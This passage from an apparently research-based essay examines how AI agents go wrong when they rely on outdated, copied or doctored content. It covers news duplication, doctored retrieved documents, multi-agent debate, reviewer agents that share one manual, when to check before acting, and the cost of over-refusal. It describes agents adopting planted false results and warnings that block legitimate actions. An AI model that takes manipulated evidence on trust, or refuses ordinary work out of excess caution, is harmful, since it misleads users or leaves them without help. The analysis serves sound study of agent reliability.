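Repetition may not have been necessary. In January 2026 Ray deliberately published another invented update on her own blog. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews presented it as fact, although her site was the only source. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. Checking those communications is more useful than counting blogs, because Google would know whether it had released an update.

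### How much news is copied

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language news articles. Their program linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. They consider this a lower bound, partly because the sample left out most of the collection and therefore many of the matching copies.

Most of this copying is ordinary journalism. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches. Removing standard text such as login notices eliminated all but three of them and hardly changed the overall figure.

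The articles date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots, and the researchers didn't measure how many were wrong. The 18.9% therefore shows how often an agent might mistake one news report for several, but not how often machine-written errors circulate today.

### Do models recognise copies?

Metales and colleagues also asked four models to judge false claims about invented people. The models could not check the claims, so they had to rely on the news reports they were given. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

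| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation even when a note identified all three as reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted 64% of the claims from one report but none from three reprints with the note, although three reprints provide the same evidence as one report. It also rejected all the true claims that came with the note.

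Removing the copies before the model sees them works better than explaining them to the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. When the copies were rewrites by a language model, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14% and lowered the share of true claims it accepted by only 2.4 percentage points.

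Text matching found none of these rewrites. The researchers found them by checking whether a later report added new names, numbers or quotations. But this test is most likely to miss ordinary rewriting by people. It caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

Newer models may handle dependent reports better if they are told how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 simulated problems, each with six reports from two sources, and stated how strongly the reports from one source were related. They then added an instruction to count each source only once.

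In the 744 problems where the errors in all six reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect probabilities without the instruction to count each source once. With the instruction, they followed it exactly and were typically off by about 21 percentage points, because it made them ignore four useful reports. The same instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the extra reports were pure repetition. A blanket rule is therefore a poor substitute for finding out whether a source's later reports add information, although outside a simulation an agent rarely has a figure for how much they add.

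### Debates between agents

Another approach is to have several agents argue about conflicting documents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, using RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that mixes several kinds of conflict. If a question asks when Michael Jordan was born, for example, one document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a doctored one gives 1998. A good answer includes both real years and leaves out 1998.

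The MADAM-RAG system gives each document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. Another component summarises the answers and explains its choice. The agents read the summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

The table compares this debate with giving one model all the documents at once. FaithEval is a different test, with contradictory documents but only one right answer per question. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every right answer and no wrong one.

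| Model | FaithEval, all at once | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, all at once | RAMDocs, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate helped a lot on FaithEval but only a little on RAMDocs, where the best system failed on about two thirds of the questions. Still, reading the documents separately makes an answer with only one supporting document more likely to reach the final response. When one valid answer had three supporting documents and another had one, debate lost less accuracy than the other methods.

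But a debate adds no evidence beyond the documents and the model's existing knowledge, and all the agents here were copies of the same model. In another test, Wang and colleagues added up to three documents that supported the same wrong answer. When the model read all the documents at once, its score fell by 46%. The debate's score also fell, though it was still the highest. MADAM-RAG assigns an agent to each document, even if several have the same origin, so three copies of a wrong page get three agents to argue for it. Grouping copies before assigning agents would probably help.

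These models date from 2024, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes agents moving towards an apparent consensus even when it is wrong, which makes the consensus look stronger to the next agent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes comparing the evidence at the points where agents' reasoning diverges, instead of counting their answers. That makes sense when at least one agent has found the right answer, but if every agent has read the same outdated guide, their reasoning may never diverge.

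Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) found that models answering radiology questions agreed more when the majority was right than when it was wrong. So agreement is a useful signal when models' mistakes come from different gaps in their knowledge, but much less useful when the mistake is in a page they all read.

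### A reviewer with the same manual

Suppose the company in the maintenance guide example adds a reviewing agent that must approve every command. The acting agent proposes `restart --clean`. The reviewer finds the command in the same guide, in the section on restarting, and approves it. The four hundred orders are still lost, and the log now includes a second agent's approval.

Using another company's model as the reviewer wouldn't solve this, because the mistake is in the guide. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that in an extreme test where all the retrieved text was corrupted, models from three vendors agreed almost perfectly and were wrong 99% of the time.

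A second check is much less useful if even some of the two agents' misses have a shared cause. Suppose the acting agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors get past both. Now suppose 30% of each agent's misses have a shared cause, such as a manual they both read. Then 3% of errors get past both agents for that reason. Each agent misses another 7% independently, so a further 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% get past both. In total, both agents miss about 3.5% of errors.

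| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that pass two checks | Errors that pass three checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If 30% of errors come from a cause that similar reviewers share, adding more such reviewers cannot bring the total error rate below 3%. The company would do better with a weaker but independent check. A check that missed a quarter of all errors would leave 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for the more careful reviewer.

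A company can estimate what share of two agents' misses have a common cause by testing both agents on old manuals with known mistakes. Suppose each agent misses 100 of 1,000 mistakes. If the misses are independent, about ten mistakes should be missed by both. If both miss 35, about 30% of each agent's misses have a common cause. The company needs to know the right answers to make this estimate. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that if all the agents work from the same fixed representation of a problem, no statistic computed from their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

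The average overlap between the agents' misses can also be much lower than the overlap in the worst cases. If the agents share 30% of their misses overall, they may still share all the misses that come from the manual, in which case the second check catches none of them.

### One wrong page, many agents

The same arithmetic applies to agents that never communicate. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident this year by following a bad restart instruction. The expected number of accidents is ten. If the agents use different manuals and make independent mistakes, there will usually be between about four and sixteen accidents. If they all follow the same manual exactly, there is a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of 1,000.

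Each company faces the same risk in both cases, so none has much reason to worry about the difference, but the supplier does, and so would an insurer that covered all the companies.

One correction to a shared page can protect everyone, but only if the agents reread the page instead of relying on saved notes. It also helps if they don't all restart their queues at once. If ten companies restart on Monday and the rest on Wednesday, the supplier has two days to correct the guide, as long as somebody notices the missing orders and reports them.

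### What makes a check independent

Different websites may take their information from the same source. An agent checking the clinic's hours could look at nine directories and learn nothing new. It would do better to phone the receptionist, who knows the hours from working there. For the queue, the help text built into version 5 would be a better second source than a blog that reproduces the supplier's guide, because the programmers probably wrote the help text when they changed the option.

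The model's memory may not be an independent source either, because the model may have learned the old hours from the same pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already consider plausible. A reviewer that relied on memory instead of the manual could therefore approve an outdated command because it matches what the reviewer remembers.

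Searching again can help if the agent changes what it is looking for. In one instruction, Yang and colleagues tell their agents to run a follow-up search with a different framing or date, to look for counterevidence from a different source. For the restart, "queue version 5 changes to clean option" would be a better search than "how to restart the queue", which would probably return the same guide.

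An agent can also check a figure by a different method. Finding a pump's data sheet again on a dealer's website confirms only that the dealer copied it. Calculating the pump's pressure from its power and flow rate could expose a misplaced decimal point in the listed pressure, unless those figures come from the same faulty sheet.

Direct observation depends least on what anyone has written. For example, the agent can query the live system for its version or try the restart on a copy of the queue. It can still misread what it observes, but the old guide can't cause that mistake.

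An agent that passes findings to another agent should also say where they came from. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. With such a record, a reviewer could see that a sub-agent's report, a colleague's summary and its own search results all came from the version 4 guide. The reviewer could then contact the supplier's support desk, though that wouldn't help if the staff there answer from the same guide.

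## When should an agent check before it acts?

An agent should check a claim before acting on it if the check would prevent more loss, on average, than it costs. In symbols, it should check when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the content is wrong for the task, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss if the agent acts on it, and c is the cost of checking. The restart that deleted four hundred orders probably met this condition easily, but an agent that trusted the guide had no idea there was anything to lose.

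### What a check is worth

Suppose 2% of pages like the maintenance guide are wrong for the task, a check catches 80% of those errors, and each check costs $5 in computing and staff time. If a mistake would cost $10,000, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160, well above its $5 cost. If a mistake would cost $50, the check prevents an average loss of only $0.80, so the agent should skip it. The check breaks even when a mistake would cost $312.50.

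Suppose a piece of content is wrong with probability p, and acting on it when it is wrong causes a loss L. Acting without a check then has an average loss of pL. If a check itself takes c and catches an error with probability d, checking first has an average loss of c + p(1 − d)L. Checking therefore reduces the average loss by pdL − c, so the agent should check when pdL is greater than c.

This assumes that the agent changes course when the check finds a problem. Checking didn't help the Qwen models that worked out the right sum and then reported the wrong one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Ronald Howard's 1966 result that information is worth getting only if it could change a decision. In the paper's example, an agent saved a customer's address sixty days ago and nothing has contradicted it since. The agent can reasonably use the address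 to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the agent can't decide when to check using a score based only on the stored address.

### When the check itself can be wrong

The rule so far leaves out false alarms and the cost of stopping. Suppose the same $5 check also rejects one good page in five, and each stop causes a delay that costs $100. The agent can act without checking, check first and stop if the page fails, or stop without checking. Here is the average cost of each choice.

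| Loss from a mistake | Go ahead | Check first | Stop without checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $1.00 | $26.40 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $200.00 | $66.20 | $100 |
| $50,000 | $1,000.00 | $226.20 | $100 |

In the $10,000 row, for example, the check costs $5, needless and justified stops cost $21.20, and the errors it misses cost $40.

When the possible loss is $50,000, the agent should decline without checking, because even a page that passes the check is too risky to act on. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, when a check is imperfect, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking and then to declining as the stakes rise. With these numbers, the agent should start checking at a possible loss of about $1,640 and start declining at about $18,450. In practice, declining would usually mean handing the job to a person who has a better way to check.

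### Why p is hard to know

Nobody has established how often agents read wrong content in ordinary use. An average would be of limited help, because the agent needs to know how likely a particular page is to be wrong for its current task. The page's age helps only if the agent also knows how fast the subject changes, and a supplier's good record is weak evidence that it has kept that page up to date.

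A model's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should check. In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues compared how confident a model was in its saved memories with how often those memories were right, and found a typical gap of about 32 percentage points. A statistical model that also considered each memory's age, source and consistency with other memories reduced the gap to about 8 points. The researchers trained it on simulated cases with known answers, but a company would need records of its own past errors to train one.

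A rough estimate of p is often enough. The rule implies that the agent should check when p is greater than c/(dL). For a $5 check and a possible loss of $10,000, that threshold is 1 in 1,600, and hardly anyone could be that sure of a guide with no version number. For a possible loss of $50, the threshold is 1 in 8, and most pages are surely less likely than that to be wrong. The difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of error changes the decision only for losses in between, such as $500.

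In the maintenance guide example, L is the bigger problem. The agent thought `--clean` deleted old log files, so it would have estimated the loss at near zero and skipped the check. When a page is wrong about what a command does, the agent's estimate of the damage is wrong too. The company should therefore base L on what a command could affect. It could treat any command that touches the order queue as a possible $10,000 loss, regardless of how the guide describes it.

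### Five ways to check

These are the main checks available for the restart, roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. Query the live system. The agent asks the queue for its version number and the number of orders waiting. It learns that the company runs version 5, which gives it a reason to find out which version the guide describes. It also learns that four hundred orders are at stake.
2. Run the step in a test copy. The agent puts some dummy orders in a copy of the queue, runs `restart --clean`, and counts them again. This reveals the deletion even if every manual is wrong, as long as the copy runs version 5. It takes more work to set up, and some actions, such as paying a stranger, are hard to rehearse realistically.
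3. Consult an independent source. The release notes for version 5 might say that the option changed. As the previous section explained, a second page helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake.
4. Ask the owner of the page. The supplier's engineers may know about the change, but they may take a day to answer.
5. Ask the user. The employee probably doesn't know what `--clean` does in version 5. But the employee does know that the company can't afford to lose its orders, so this is a weak check on the facts and a good one on what the user wants.

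Asking the user a question also takes up their time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. The tests were about unclear requests, so they don't show that users can tell when a manual is wrong.

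The strongest check sometimes also takes the least time and compute. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) estimates that a check written in code takes microseconds, while asking a model to judge takes seconds and uses tokens. Comparing two version numbers needs only code, so an agent can do it before every command. The paper also warns against using code for questions that need judgement. Its example is a program that approves any disclosure that mentions a conflict of interest, even if no one has assessed whether the conflict was material.

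A cheap check can make an expensive one unnecessary. Suppose a page has a 2% chance of being wrong, and acting on it if it is wrong would lose $10,000. A test copy costs $40 to set up and catches 90% of errors, so it prevents $180 of loss on average and is worth using. But suppose the agent first runs a version query that costs almost nothing, catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If the page passes, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 0.4%. The test copy would then prevent only about $37 of loss on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent should skip it.

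### Limiting the loss without finding the error

A company can also reduce L, which helps even when nobody suspects the page. Suppose it spends $2 to copy the waiting orders before each restart, which cuts the cost of a mistake from $10,000 to $100. The copy saves 0.02 × $9,900 = $198 on average, more than the $5 check saves. With the copy in place, the check would prevent only $1.60 of loss, so it would no longer be worth $5.

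The queue's designers could make the step reversible. If `--clean` moved orders to a holding area for a week instead of deleting them, the employee could put them back.

Making a change in stages limits the damage one mistake can do. Suppose the company divides its four hundred orders evenly among ten queues. The agent restarts one queue, counts its orders before and after, and continues only if the numbers match. The stale command then deletes forty orders instead of all four hundred. Without the count, the agent would see the first queue working normally and restart the other nine.

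Amazon's plan for "controlled friction" also concentrates effort where L is largest, but Roytburg gives no figures on whether it has prevented any outages.

Finally, an agent that can't resolve a conflict can tell the user about it. It might write, "The guide recommends `--clean`, but I couldn't confirm what that option does in version 5." If the employee reads this before the restart, the warning may prevent the loss. A later warning is less useful, but it gives the employee a reason to look for missing orders while a backup still exists.

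### Telling agents to verify

The simplest way to get an agent to check more is to ask it to. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The "Compare" instruction told the model to compare the tool's result with the model's own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to run one different follow-up check if the result conflicted with either. "Disclose" told it to report any conflict and explain its choice.

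In this table, accuracy is for runs with correct tool results and adoption is for runs with corrupted ones.

| | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
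| Code accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Verify is the best of the three overall because it made the models adopt fewer wrong answers with every tool and didn't meaningfully lower accuracy. But the models still repeated 70% of the wrong answers they found in search.

Even that improvement is a little smaller than it looks, because the instructions changed how often models searched, and so which questions exposed them to a wrong answer. On questions where a model saw the wrong answer both with and without the instruction, Verify lowered search adoption by 4.0 points and Compare by 5.3. The effects also varied widely between models. Verify lowered search adoption by 11.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 8.0 for Muse Glimmer, but made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B or GPT-5.4 mini.

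Nearly all of the accuracy lost in search with the Compare instruction came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five averaged about 95% with or without the instruction. Qwen saw the planted answer in only 49% of corrupted runs with the instruction, down from 90% without it. It had probably stopped searching on many questions and answered them from memory, which is much less accurate.

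Verify depends on the model detecting a conflict, so it should help least when the model lacks the correct information. Consistent with this, adoption fell from 72.6% to 66.5% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 77.6% for facts that change quickly. An agent with no information about version 5 would have no reason to question `--clean`, so the company would do better to require a version check before every restart. The test may understate Verify's benefit, because its follow-up searches also returned doctored results, which is harsher than the real web.

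The Disclose instruction barely changed the answers. Its main purpose was to have the model warn users, but these scores measure only whether a model used the wrong value.

### Training models to resist

Training has so far done less than a short instruction in the prompt to protect models from wrong search results. Yang and colleagues trained three models to handle such results. They tried showing a model successful runs, some of which involved resisting a wrong result, training it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that resisted, and rewarding it for correct answers whether or not the search results were right. This table shows adoption rates in search.

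| Model | Untrained | Successful runs | Paired answers | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

Only the paired answers lowered adoption in all three models, and for two of them the drop was small enough to be chance. Training on successful runs made two models worse and also reduced accuracy with correct results, from 94.5% to 85.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. When a smaller Gemma model was trained to imitate a teacher model, its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to 73.0% at best, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

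These were small experiments, with 258 example runs, 327 pairs of answers and 452 questions for the reward method. They don't rule out better results from a large developer.

Kanaan and colleagues got much larger effects by training two small models to refuse false notices. On real scams and false claims not seen in training, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, and it still carried out 97% of genuine requests. The models first rated each notice's credibility. Without that step, Llama's rate fell only from 92% to 71%, and the result varied a lot between training runs. Scams also contain clues that a model can learn to recognise, which may be absent from an honest page with last year's opening hours.

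### What the agent falls back on

Rejecting a wrong source helps little unless the agent has something better to do next. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeats a search and accepts the result only if the answers are consistent enough. When most of the evidence was bad, it rejected nearly all the corrupted results that reached Qwen2.5-7B and let none through in the measured cases. The model's answers improved only a little, because it then had to rely on its own knowledge.

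Going by the earlier HotpotQA scores, a perfect filter that only removed bad results would raise Qwen2.5-7B no higher than its score with no results, which is about half its score with good ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.9 without evidence, and the filter tested made it do worse. Prompting the models to be sceptical brought only modest gains.

Zhang and colleagues call their evidence directional because a more detailed test didn't consistently meet the threshold they set in advance. The models are also old, but the basic point doesn't depend on the model, since removing a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one.

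This particular filter would also have accepted the maintenance guide, because searching for it twice returns the same text.

An agent often has a better fallback than guessing. If it can't confirm the restart command, it can leave the queue running slowly and call an engineer. The company loses some time but no orders. A hospital may not be able to wait if its system has stopped working completely, so the system's operators need to prepare a safe alternative in advance.

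### The cost of too much doubt

A warning can make an agent safer but less useful. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about false information, its rate of harmful actions on false notices fell from 29% to 7%, but its rate of correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89% to 48%.

Whether the warning is worth using depends on how common false notices are. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 notices and 2% are false. The warning would prevent 44 harmful actions among the 200 false notices and block 4,018 correct actions among the 9,800 genuine ones, or about 91 correct actions blocked for every harmful one prevented. That makes sense for large payments but not for calendar entries.

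Checking everything can be just as bad as checking too little. Wang and colleagues tested agents on simulated app tasks, half of them with outdated memories. Agents that never checked completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 11.0% for agents that checked before every action. Constant checking reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 6.3%, but it also blocked almost half of the safe ones. A system that weighed the stakes of each action did better, completing 28.0% of tasks with 7.9% harmful actions. A simpler system that didn't adapt its checks along the way completed slightly more tasks, 30.5%, with 8.4% harmful actions.

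The same researchers reported seemingly stronger results in their other test, where their system carried out every safe action and none of the harmful ones it had to judge, while spending 34% less on checks than the simpler system. But two thirds of the proposed actions in that test were unsafe, so caution helped far more often than it would in an ordinary office. About 7% of runs still caused harm once the researchers included mistakes in the agents' planning. Both tests used agents' own saved memories, which may be easier to judge than a supplier's web page.

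### Correcting the page

Every agent that reads a wrong page has to do its own check, while one correction helps all later readers, so someone has to be responsible for making it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research showing that most software projects contain outdated references to code at some point, and that a single person often maintains an open-source project's architecture documents. A named owner gives readers someone to contact, but the company also needs a replacement when that person leaves.

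A page's review date is when its owner should next check it, and the right interval between reviews depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose a clinic changes its opening hours every two years on average, and the page's owner corrects any error at each review. The page would be out of date about 6% of the time if it were reviewed every three months, and about 21% of the time if it were reviewed yearly. The owner should review a page more often if agents consult it a lot or take risky actions based on it.

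For software, a release is a better trigger for reviewing guides than a date. When the supplier changed `--clean`, it could have searched its guides for that option and updated every page that mentioned it. An ordinary code checker wouldn't have caught the problem. *DocSync* (2026), which describes a small prototype for repairing documentation, notes that such tools miss changes in behaviour when the interface looks the same. *READU* (2026) describes a system that finds contradictions between a project's documentation and its code, and has an agent draft the smallest possible correction. In one case, the system replaced an outdated instruction in a Linux guide.

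Evidence from one code repository suggests that agents can find these errors in real documents. In that repository, studied in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a monthly audit by an AI agent found 22 outdated statements that the maintainer then corrected.

The most detailed trial took place at Amazon. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system for the support desk of a service that analyses experiments. One agent drafts an answer to each customer's question using only the documentation, and another compares the draft with a human engineer's reply. If the reply contains information missing from the documentation, the system records the gap and drafts a correction for a person to review. For example, a customer asked why an analysis job had disappeared. The agent gave plausible explanations, but the engineer knew that maintenance had restarted the job, which then hit an undocumented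 time limit.

Over 43 days, the system handled 499 support tickets and found 92 gaps. Masoero then had the agent answer 35 of the same questions again using the corrected documents. A panel of AI judges, not told which answer was newer, preferred the new one in 25 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

This is good evidence that fixing documents improves an agent's answers, but weaker evidence about outdated pages, because more than 90% of the gaps were missing information. The part of the system most likely to catch something like the `--clean` error, which monitored code changes, found nothing during the trial. Masoero tested the agent only on the questions that had exposed the gaps, and didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the corrections. The trial also didn't measure harmful actions, so we can't tell how much damage such repairs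 would prevent.

Agents outside the organisation could report errors too. The agent restarting the queue could have told the supplier which page was wrong, which version it had tested and what happened to the dummy orders. Such a report can make a check worthwhile even when one user has little to lose. In the $50 example, a $5 check prevented only 80 cents of loss. But if another 50 agents would have used the page in the same way, and the report led to a correction, the check would prevent $40.80 of loss (51 × $0.80).

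The user who pays for the check gets only 80 cents of that benefit, so a supplier that wants reports should make them easy to send. The supplier should also confirm each report before changing anything. Masoero required human approval for every correction because a wrong one would become the official answer for later users and their agents.
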